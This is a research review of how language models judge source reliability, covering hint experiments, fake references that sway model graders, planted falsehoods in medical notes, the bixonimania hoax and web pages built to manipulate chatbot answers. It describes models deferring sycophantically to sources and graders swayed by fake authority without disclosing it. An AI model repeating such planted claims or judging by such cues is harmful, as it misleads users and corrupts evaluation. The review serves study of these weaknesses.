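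Newer models in the test judged claims better, but not sources. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.032. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice an implausible number, whereas judging a source takes specific knowledge that training may not provide. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models could rate the sites moderately well when asked. The results give no direct evidence about models after GPT-5, but they are a reason not to assume that source discernment improves along with other abilities.

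### Could ignoring the source be sensible?

In Learn2Discern, only one claim in five was true, whichever site it came from, so the sites' names did not help to predict which claims were true. The models had no way to know this, because each trial showed them one question and one claim. They could use only their general knowledge that some news sites are right more often than others. The benchmark therefore tests whether models follow the sensible rule of moving more toward claims from reliable sites, even though following it would not have made them more accurate in this experiment.

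A better defence is that a model can often reject a claim because of its content. If it is sure that a spider has eight legs, it should ignore a claim of 24 from the best newspaper in the world. Its movement would then be zero for every site, and so would its source discernment. This could account for some of the low scores, but the models' answers show that they were not filtering claims in this way very well:

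| What happened | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| The first answer was right and the model kept it | 28.3% |
| The first answer was wrong and the model moved toward the truth | 21.3% |
| The first answer was wrong and the model kept it | 20.1% |
| The first answer was wrong and the model moved further from the truth | 22.1% |
| The first answer was right and the model gave it up | 8.2% |

Overall, the models moved away from the truth in about 30% of trials and toward it in 21%. The defence works best for GPT-5, which kept 92% of its correct answers and had the highest truth discernment, so its low score for sources may not have mattered much. It works badly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave up almost half of its correct answers when a site contradicted them.

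A model might also suspect that a user who attributes an absurd figure to a respected outlet has misquoted it. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this possibility with GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. They either told the models that they had searched the web and confirmed the site's claim, or presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04, with no significant change from the original wording. With 2,000 trials per condition, the test could have missed a small improvement but not a large one.

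A harder objection to answer is that the expert ratings describe how sites report the news, and a site that publishes conspiracy theories about vaccines may still copy a World Bank statistic correctly. Good and bad outlets may therefore differ less on questions like these than their ratings suggest. If so, an ideal reasoner would show positive but fairly modest source discernment, and nobody knows exactly how modest. It is harder to justify popularity having about twice the effect of reliability.

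Of the 144 Americans who rated the final version of the survey question, 96% agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.

### A professor, a friend and a dog

None of these experiments gives the model a source's accuracy, so none can check whether the model shifts its answer by the amount Bayes' rule implies. Guo and colleagues made this check in October 2026 with three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions: "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" In other versions the hint came from "my friend" or "my dog". The suggested answer could be right or wrong. They estimated the probability of each answer by having the models reason and answer up to 500 times for each combination of question and hint.

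The professor's hint raised the log-odds of the named answer by an average of 3.86 for Qwen and 3.42 for Gemma. The dog's hint raised them by 2.40 and 2.08, and the friend's had about the same effect as the dog's. On a question with four equally likely answers, a shift of 2.40 raises the probability of the named answer from 25% to 79%, and a shift of 3.86 raises it to 94%. Qwen therefore correctly gave the professor more weight than the dog, but it treated the dog like a source that is right 79% of the time.

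The average shift was nearly the same whether the model had initially given the named answer a probability of 10% or 90%. The hint also left the other answers in roughly the same proportions to one another. In symbols, if p(j) is the probability of answer j without a hint, and the hint names answer i, the new probabilities are approximately:

- for the named answer: p(i) × exp(Δ), divided by a total that makes all the probabilities sum to 1
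- for every other answer: p(j), divided by the same total

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Bayes' rule has exactly this form when a source has known accuracy r and picks its errors at random, with Δ = log(3r/(1 − r)) on a four-option question. So the models' answers changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though Δ could still have been too large or too small.

Guo and colleagues split Δ into a part that depends on the source and a part that depends on the question and the suggested answer. The second part was large. When the dog's hint had an unusually strong effect on a question, the friend's hint usually did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. Under Bayes' rule, Δ depends only on the source if the source is equally accurate on every question.

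To test the size of Δ, they replaced the dog and the professor with a predictor. They told the model that the predictor was right with a given probability and otherwise picked one of the three wrong answers at random.

| Stated accuracy | Shift by Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
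| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

A predictor with 0% accuracy is never right, so a model should rule out the answer it chooses. Both models instead became much more likely to give that answer. Qwen's shift of +2.00 would be correct for a source with about 71% accuracy. Under Bayes' rule, the shift should rise by 5.89 as stated accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, but it rose by 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Qwen came close to the correct value for a very accurate source, while Gemma gave too much weight to bad sources and too little to good ones.

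The models could make a named answer less likely. When the professor said the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But when the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the log-odds of the hinted answer still rose slightly, by about 0.44 in both. Putting a hint in a mock web page and warning the model not to rely on it reduced the hint's effect by 1 to 2 units but did not remove it.

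A possible cause is training that rewards models for agreeing with people. Guo and colleagues built a tiny model for an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. Afterwards, even the uninformative source substantially changed the model's answers. They couldn't check whether this had happened to the three real models because they had no access to the intermediate stages of training.

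All three models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, because sampling so many answers from a large model is too expensive. A frontier model might not take advice from a source that is always wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), another October study, reports a more favourable result. Models followed a false claim more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. They also followed outside sources that seemed credible far more often than they followed the user's own belief. The effect of stated accuracy is consistent with the results for Qwen, whose shift also grew with stated accuracy but was still far too large for poor sources.

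The right weight for a source's claim also changes as evidence comes in. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares small models with a Bayesian reference that discounts an unreliable source's claim from the start and drops the claim once observations contradict it. Gemma-3-12B discounted the claim but didn't drop it, Qwen3-8B dropped it without having discounted it first, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither.

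### When the prompt contains a track record

Models do much better when they can see how often a source has been right. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, November 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a log of 20 weeks of river forecasts by two people in a fictional village. One had been right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated how likely new claims were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100.

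All six models rated a new river forecast higher when it came from the more accurate forecaster. The difference ranged from 15.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 41.1 for Qwen3.5 27B. If the two possible outcomes were equally likely beforehand, forecasters with 90% and 50% records should get ratings of about 90 and 50, a difference of about 40. Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (37.8) were close to that, but the difference for GPT-5, which Guan ran with minimal reasoning, was only 19.3.

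It is less clear how much a good record on the river should count on other subjects. Five of the models also favoured the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points on hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. In GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 the difference was about as large as for the river, which seems too generous, since someone who reads water levels well may know nothing about disease. The same five models barely used the record for claims about spirits. They gave those claims a probability of almost zero to begin with, which left little room for a difference, but four of the five still used the record less for spirits than for natural causes when the prompt described a village where spirits exist.

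These results make it unlikely that models simply lack the ability to weigh a source. Guan's prompt contained the evidence of reliability, and the new forecasts were very similar to the old ones. But in Learn2Discern, a model had to recall a news site's reputation without a reminder and apply it to a question about something else.

### Why a clear ranking and almost no discernment can both be right

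The sources invented by Schuster and colleagues have names that make their type obvious, so a model needs no special knowledge to tell a civil registry from @GrantedMortal7505. All 132 sources in Learn2Discern are news sites, so a model has to know something about each one. Names alone can't explain the whole difference in results, though, because Khan and colleagues found strong preferences among individual outlets. But they didn't test whether the outlets that models prefer are more reliable. If models mostly prefer famous outlets, they will rank outlets consistently and still score close to zero when an experiment separates fame from reliability, as Learn2Discern does. Both Schuster and colleagues and Ashkinaze and colleagues found that popularity matters.

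A model can also rank sources consistently while preferring some only slightly to others. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models that Schuster and colleagues tested, preferred a government agency to a missing source by 29.6 percentage points but to a social media user by only 3.4. Such a small difference is easy to detect in an average over thousands of pairs, but it would hardly show in a correlation calculated from single answers, which vary for many other reasons.

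How strongly a model seems to favor reliable sources also depends on the number of claims in the prompt, and the hint study suggests why. For Qwen 3.5 2B, the dog's hint added 2.40 to the log-odds of the named answer and the professor's added 3.86, so most of the effect was the same whoever gave the hint. In a test with one claim at a time, this shared effect dominates, and the model seems to accept hints from any source. If the dog and the professor backed different answers in the same prompt and their effects added up, the shared part would cancel. The remaining difference of 1.46 would make the professor's answer about 4.3 times as likely as the dog's, and the same model would seem to clearly prefer the better source.

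The same arithmetic would explain why repetition has such a strong effect. If each copy of the dog's hint added another 2.40, two copies would add 4.80, exceeding the professor's 3.86. This extrapolates from one small model, and Guo and colleagues tested neither rival hints nor repeated ones. But it is consistent with the reversal that Schuster and colleagues saw in all 13 models they tested.

How much a source matters also depends on what the model already knows. When a test uses invented people and places, only the source separates two equally plausible claims. In Learn2Discern, the model has just given its own answer, and if it is confident, it has good reason to change that answer little for any source. Song and colleagues found direct evidence that sources matter more when other information is missing. Some products in their shopping tests had no price in the description, and agents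 justified choosing one by saying that the shop was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, the preference for the favored shop weakened in all five models they tested, by 28.3 points in Tulu 3 8B but only 2.8 in Qwen3.5 27B. Missing information therefore explained much of the preference in some models and little of it in others.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the view that a single number for trust in a source cannot predict how far a claim will move a model. The effect also depends on how well the model can solve the problem and how much it already favours the suggested answer. The same evidence can help on problems that a model finds hard and hurt on those it can already solve. A model may even check a suggested answer, explicitly reject it and then give it anyway. Claims were more persuasive when the model already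 leaned toward them, which is hard to reconcile with the constant average shift in the hint study. The results may differ because Guo and colleagues averaged over many questions in three small models.

Prior knowledge can't fully explain the models' poor performance in Learn2Discern, however, because their first answers were wrong in about 64% of trials. In those trials they needed outside help, and the site's reliability should have mattered most. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that, across 65 combinations of model and dataset, models tended to make better use of outside claims on datasets where their own answers were already more accurate (a correlation of 0.58). Models may therefore be worst at deciding what to believe on the web when they search it because they don't know the answer.

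## Does text that looks authoritative persuade models?

Even a text by an unknown author can look authoritative if it sounds certain, uses technical vocabulary, cites studies or follows the layout of a hospital record. These features are some evidence of reliability, since careful writers cite studies more often than careless ones, but anyone can imitate them. In an early experiment, models mostly ignored such features. In later experiments, references and official settings seemed to mislead even strong models, while a confident tone had little effect by itself.

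### Relevance before style

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduces ConflictingQA, a collection of disputed yes-or-no questions with real web pages on both sides. GPT-4 wrote the questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers searched Google for pages supporting each answer and kept the 512-token passage from each page that best matched the question. One passage on aspartame reported a study that found a 13% higher risk of cancer in people who consumed a lot of artificial sweetener. Another quoted industry groups attacking the agency that called aspartame a possible carcinogen. The researchers left out web addresses, dates and page headings, so the models saw only the text of the passages.

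In each trial a model read one passage for Yes and one for No, and had to answer using only those two texts. The measure of how convincing a passage is, its win rate, is a simple fraction:

win rate = (trials in which the model gave the passage's answer) / (all trials with that passage)

Models saw each passage paired with at least five opposing passages, in both orders. A Yes passage paired with six opposing passages would have 12 trials, and if a model answered Yes in nine of them, the passage's win rate would be 75%.

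For four of five models, including Llama 2, the best predictor of a high win rate was how closely the passage matched the wording and topic of the question. The exception was GPT-4, but only 38 passages were left for its analysis. Reading ease and variety of vocabulary did not predict win rates. Wan and colleagues then edited the Yes passages and compared each edit with a control that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Win rates rose when the researchers stuffed a passage with keywords from the question or added a line at the top saying that the text was about the question. Win rates did not rise, and sometimes fell, when they added scientific references or an author's contact details, or rewrote the passage to sound more confident, technical or objective, although people tend to treat several of these features as signs of quality.

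Some of the edits for relevance also made the answer clearer. One added a sentence that stated the answer outright, which is a good reason for a model to choose that answer if it may use only the text. The rewrites for style may have made the answer less clear, since technical language can obscure a conclusion. But the line announcing the topic also made the text more persuasive, which is hard to justify because the line contained no evidence.

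When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate a passage's credibility from one to five, the ratings had little relation to the win rates. Similarly, models' ratings of news sites don't match how much those sites sway them.

The five models are now several generations old, and ConflictingQA left some signs of authority untested. Its passages had no headings or addresses, so they couldn't look like official documents.

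### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues published a large study of official documents in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an account from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, they used false medical claims in three settings: real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added, common health myths from the forum site Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives the study's scale as 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai mentions nine models and over a million.

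Dennstädt reports that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of cases when it was in a hospital note and in 8.9% when it came from Reddit. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) puts the overall rate at about 32%. The models missed many of the false recommendations even with the neutral version of the prompt, which, according to Science-Based Medicine, asked them to look for misinformation or fabricated content.

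The two settings contained different claims, although press coverage has presented the result as the same falsehood succeeding in one setting and failing in the other. The health myths on Reddit and articles debunking them have been around for years, so a model may have learned from pretraining that the myths are false. The recommendations in the notes were new, and each was a single line in an otherwise genuine record. Part of the fivefold gap could therefore come from the claims themselves or from how well the surrounding text hid them. Isolating the effect of the setting would have required testing each claim in both settings.

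A second part of the study gives cleaner evidence because it varied how each claim was presented. The researchers presented each claim neutrally and then with ten kinds of bad argument, most of which made the models less likely to accept it. Saying that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average. Only a warning that ignoring the claim could have serious medical consequences and an endorsement from a senior clinician raised acceptance. The endorsement's effect is close to that of a named source, since the clinician is vouching for the claim.

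The models also differed widely in how often they accepted false claims. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% overall, and some small models accepted more than 60%. Models with extra medical training were not reliably safer. One of them accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

### A disease that doesn't exist

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition of the eyelids called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, she and her team published two blog posts and uploaded two papers to a preprint server, where researchers share studies before other experts have reviewed them.

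Anyone who read the papers would have seen that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", as Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up and that its 50 patients did not exist. According to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, the author's university was fictional, the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, and the funding came from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The disease's name was also a clue, because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no real eye condition would have in its name.

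Within weeks, chatbots were describing the disease as real. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and recommended seeing an ophthalmologist, and the search service Perplexity said it affected one in 90,000 people. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, but others were responses to descriptions of symptoms. When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids to a chatbot, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

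The usual explanation is that the papers looked like medical research. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* reports that Omar, the first author of the hospital-note study, commented on the hoax that models are more likely to elaborate on false information in formal medical writing. That may well be right, but the hoax can't confirm it. The chatbots also picked up the blog posts, according to Osmanovic Thunström, and no second invented disease appeared only in blogs for comparison. Going by the dates in Hindustan Times, one of the papers may not have been online when Copilot answered.

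Relevance explains much of the result even if the papers' format had no effect. A web search for an invented word returns only pages that use it, and in 2024 all of those pages treated the disease as real. Unlike the questions in ConflictingQA, the hoax had no pages arguing against it. The speed of the result suggests that the chatbots found the papers by searching. If so, the missed warning signs are less surprising, because many search systems pass on only the passage that best matches the question. That passage would include a definition of bixonimania but probably not the thanks to Starfleet Academy. For red eyelids, the model listed several real conditions before bixonimania, which also fits this explanation.

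One of the fake papers also misled human researchers, who cited it in the journal *Cureus* as evidence of an emerging condition. The journal retracted their article after *Nature* contacted it.

Later answers were inconsistent. Futurism reported that when *Nature* asked ChatGPT about the disease, it replied that the term was probably made up, but a few days later it said the disease was real. About a month after the article appeared, a columnist for Hindustan Times got the reply that bixonimania was not a standard medical term and might be a typing error. This answer was better, but it doesn't clearly show better judgement of sources, because a model that had searched the web by then would probably have found coverage of the hoax.

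### Fake references

References are easier to study than whole documents, because an experimenter can add them to a sentence without changing the rest. Much of this work concerns models that act as graders, choosing the better of two answers. Developers use such graders to compare models and to provide rewards in training, so a grader that favors answers with fake references could train other models to invent them.

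*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three graders on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, with the wrong one made to look better. In the first test, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions and used scholarly jargon, while the right answer was plain. In the second, the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant. In the third, the wrong answer had equations, headings and neat steps, while the right one was plain text. Each test had 500 pairs. The table shows how often each grader chose the right answer, where guessing would give 50%.

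| Grader | Wrong answer has fake references | Wrong answer sounds certain | Wrong answer has a professional layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

These figures don't include the graders' accuracy on the undecorated pairs, so they don't directly show how large each effect is. But the tests of references and certainty both used questions from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. Gemma picked the right answer 93% of the time when the wrong one merely sounded certain, but did no better than chance when the wrong one had references, so hard questions can't explain the lower score. The test of layout used mathematics problems, where a grader can check the working for itself.

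The graders' explanations suggest that they sometimes preferred an answer with a fake reference even though they could tell it was fake. Yin and colleagues asked Claude to review its choices for bias, and it corrected only 28 of the 106 it had got wrong in the test of references. When it stood by a choice, it typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still called the choice unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Warning Claude about fake authority before it chose worked better, correcting 62 of the 106.

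*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) lists earlier studies in which graders preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and were swayed by authority cues and attractive formatting. A grader's explanation may not reveal these biases. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), graders favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's or a model's, but almost never mentioned the label in their explanations. Giving graders tools doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a grader that inspected the results of a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but still marked the run as failed because a false note from an "expert" said something was wrong.

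In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested how seven models respond to single claims, true or false, each with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Another model judged whether each response was accurate. Fabricated citations raised error rates most on true claims, where all seven models got worse, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. GPT 5.4 mini's error rate on these claims rose from 17.6% without a citation to 37.3% with a fabricated one, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 32.1% to 47.1%.

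Khurana and colleagues attribute this to "authority pressure", but their results suggest a different explanation for several models. A model that deferred to citations would make fewer errors on true claims that had them. In GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, fake citations *reduced* errors on false claims by roughly 7 to 14 points. These models apparently became more sceptical of any claim with a citation, true or false. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on false claims as well as true ones. Deference would predict the increase on false claims, but that increase was less than 5 points.

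The suspicion was partly reasonable, because half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. A legal claim might cite a medical journal, for example. DeepSeek V3.2 got 7% of legal claims wrong when they had legal citations, and 36% of the same claims wrong when the citations came from other fields. But the mismatch can't fully explain the suspicion, because the field of the citation made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5. A bad citation is also a poor reason to deny a fact that the model already knows.

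The prestige of the journal named in a fake citation had no consistent effect in any of the seven models, although models strongly prefer some named journals to others when they compare two texts directly. The position of the citation mattered more. Errors were usually most common when the prompt opened with "According to" and the source, and least common when it gave only an author's name and a year.

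### What a model can check

Knowing the right answer only partly protects a model from a falsehood that looks authoritative. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then added misleading text credited to friends, blogs, or academic papers and famous news outlets. Accuracy fell for all four models they tested, and it fell further when the text was credited to blogs or to papers and news outlets than when it was credited to friends.

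How far it fell depended on how much else the model knew about the subject. For each fact, Xu and colleagues asked about eight related questions and combined the results in a score:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model answered the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same figures for the m related questions. If a model always gets the original question right, and gets two related questions right 100% and 25% of the time, its score is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. On the 35% of facts with the lowest scores, one misleading text cut accuracy from nearly 100% to between 75% and 80%, depending on the model. On the 35% with the highest scores, accuracy stayed between 85% and 88%. Models are therefore easier to mislead about facts they have learned in isolation, even facts they seem completely sure of.

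More reasoning did not reliably help. When Qwen3 30B reasoned step by step before answering, its accuracy on the low-scoring facts dropped from 75% to 59%. Asking it to reconsider after it had answered raised accuracy to 84%. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap between well-connected and isolated facts did not clearly narrow as models got larger.

A model's ability to check the content doesn't explain why references had different effects in two of the main experiments. In ConflictingQA, the models were instructed to set their own knowledge aside, and adding references to a passage still didn't help it. Yin and colleagues' graders could use what they knew, but references misled them badly. The difference in task is a more likely explanation. Models in ConflictingQA had to answer a question from two passages, which is easiest with the passage that addresses the question most directly. A grader has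 to decide which answer is better, and references are normally a sign of a better answer. The task may not explain everything, because the models also come from different generations and the two teams used different models to write their fake references.

Evidence that confident wording has its own effect is weaker. It didn't make passages in ConflictingQA more persuasive. In Yin and colleagues' test, it could have lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by at most 1 percentage point and that of the other two graders by at most 7 or 8, even if they would otherwise have made no mistakes. Part of any drop may come from the hesitant wording of the right answer, since *Grounded but Not Immune* cites earlier work in which graders marked down expressions of uncertainty. Eyal Klang, one of the leaders of the hospital-note study, said in a statement published by Mount Sinai that models can treat "confident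 medical language as true by default". But the study's comparison between notes and Reddit changed the claim, setting and tone together, so it can't show what tone contributed.

These limits apply mainly to questions that the models could answer on their own. On an unfamiliar subject, a precise and assured description might be more persuasive, because the model has little other information to judge it by. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stronger and weaker versions of evidence for science questions, both containing the right answer. The stronger version might be more detailed, or report a controlled experiment instead of a witness's account. Both models stated higher confidence with the stronger version, as a careful reader should, but their answers were not always more accurate.

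## Which sources do AI search assistants rely on, and what goes wrong?

In a controlled test, a researcher usually chooses the source and puts its claim in the prompt. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity find their own sources on the web, so their answers also depend on what the search returns. They mostly link to respectable sources when reliable writers have covered a subject well. Most documented failures concern subjects that few reliable writers have covered, and some people now build websites specifically for those subjects.

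### From question to citation

An assistant first turns the user's question into search queries, often several. Google says in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that its AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) can run related searches in the background and combine the results. Reliability already matters at this step, because a question that assumes something false can produce queries that match the pages spreading it.

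A search engine then ranks the pages that match. Low-ranked pages never reach the model, so an engine that demotes unreliable sites can protect even a model that is bad at judging sources. The model next chooses which results to open, often from little more than a title, an address and a short extract, so it has to judge the source mainly by reputation. Then it reads passages from the chosen pages and writes an answer, and it should weigh the sources as it does so. In controlled tests of this last step, a news site's reliability had almost no effect on how much models changed their answers.

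Finally, the assistant attaches citations, which can be wrong even when the pages are good. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. The older *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Tools invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites, although an ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original among the first three results. Some of the publishers block the tools' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), which may explain some of these errors.

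### What assistants cite on disputed claims

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, took 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs. They reworded each claim so that a search would be less likely to lead straight to its source article. Software then typed six prompts per claim into the ordinary web version of each assistant, with search switched on. Half the prompts were written as if by a user who wanted to check the claim, and half as if by one who believed it.

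The researchers rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check and left out unrated sites. The shares in the two middle columns don't add up to 100% because some sites fall in between.

| Assistant | Links per answer | Credible | Not credible | Answers citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
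| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

Perplexity's figure in the last column is low partly because Perplexity gave fewer links. GPT-5 gave more than three times as many, so it had more chances to include a non-credible one, but each of its links was also more likely to be non-credible. GPT-4o's share of non-credible links rose from 1.8% for the sceptical user to 2.7% for the believer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

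In 58 of 600 conversations, GPT-5 automatically switched to a mode in which it reasoned at length before answering. In those conversations, 85.8% of the links were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The system may have chosen this mode for questions that differed in other ways, but the gap appeared in all five topics.

These results are reassuring only for falsehoods that have already been debunked. Between 16% and 35% of each assistant's links went to fact-checking sites, but a new rumour won't have been fact-checked yet. Occasional failures were also worse than the averages suggest. Qwen Chat rarely cited an unreliable site, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on such sites. The links also don't show which pages the model read but didn't cite. Vykopal and colleagues point to earlier work in which assistants opened many pages and cited few, or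 answered without opening any.

### SourceBench

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 questions that are more typical of what people ask assistants than questions about conspiracy theories. They include shopping requests, factual puzzles, debates and questions from the forum Quora. The study rated 3,996 pages that came from eight assistants, three search tools built for AI systems, and Google's ordinary search.

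Each page got a score from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three of them concern the content: whether it answers the question, whether its claims are accurate and verifiable, and whether its tone is neutral. The other five are how recent the page is, how open the site is about its owner, whether a named author with credentials stands behind the text, the site's reputation, and how easy the page is to read around the advertisements. The content measures count one and a half times as much as the others:

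score = 100 × (1.5 × sum of the three content scores + sum of the other five) / 47.5

The divisor is the highest total a page could get. The table shows seven of the 12 systems.

| System | Relevance | Accuracy | Site's reputation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee (search tool) | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
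| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.08 | 81.3 |
| Google Search | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.69 | 4.08 | 4.18 | 78.5 |
| Tavily (search tool) | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

GPT-5's pages were slightly less relevant than Google's but came from much better sites. Yet GPT-5 showed almost no source discernment when Ashkinaze and colleagues gave it one claim at a time. Its advantage in site quality therefore probably comes from how the whole system searches for and selects pages, rather than how the model weighs a page after reading it.

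The systems ranked below GPT-5 have similar scores. A language model assigned those scores, and on 45 pages that two graduate students had also graded, its average error was 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the measure. Averaging over hundreds of pages removes random errors, but it wouldn't remove any tendency to overrate pages that merely look authoritative.

Perplexity ranked first among the four assistants that Vykopal and colleagues tested, but tenth of 12 in SourceBench. The two evaluations used different questions, product versions and ways of rating sources. GPT-5's rank may depend on how often it reasoned, since the links it gave when reasoning were about as credible as Perplexity's. Neither ranking reliably shows which assistant has better sources in general.

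Jin and colleagues also tried to separate the search tool's contribution from the model's. DeepSeek's models have no built-in search, so the researchers could connect one version that reasons step by step and one that doesn't to either Tavily, the worst of the three search tools, or Gensee, the best.

| Model | Search tool | Published score | Score by the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | Tavily | 70.1 | 79.0 |
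| Without reasoning | Gensee | 76.0 | 85.4 |
| With reasoning | Tavily | 75.8 | 85.6 |
| With reasoning | Gensee | 74.1 | 83.4 |

They conclude that good search can replace reasoning and even outperform it. The claim that it outperforms reasoning rests on a lead of 0.2 points, which is far too small to mean anything. The published totals also don't match the eight component scores, and recalculating them with the formula reverses the order. One of the five researchers works for GenseeAI, which makes the winning tool. A more modest finding holds with either set of totals. A better search tool and a reasoning model each raised the score by about six points, and using both brought no further gain.

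One shopping request suggests why. A user wanted a laptop that met several requirements, but each page Tavily returned covered only one. The simpler model used the pages as they were. The reasoning model identified the missing requirements and searched again for them, so its judgement helped by changing what it retrieved.

### One page with no competition

In 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested a tip that people were manipulating chatbots simply by publishing articles on their own websites. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wrote an article ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and cited a South Dakota contest he had made up. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted that he was a champion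 hot-dog eater, and the trick takes about 20 minutes.

Germain wanted a story, and he chose a subject that almost nobody had ever searched for. His page had no competition, just as the fake papers on bixonimania had none in 2024, so the search engine could hardly have returned a better one. But a careful reader would have noticed that the only evidence for Germain's talent came from his own website.

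Shoppers can lose money in the same way. Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, and Gauge, which analyses AI search, put the same questions about 151 brands to three assistants in September 2026. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured, and it defines risk broadly. Of the 718 domains it flagged, 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were inactive, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). An inactive domain can't defraud anyone until somebody registers it again.

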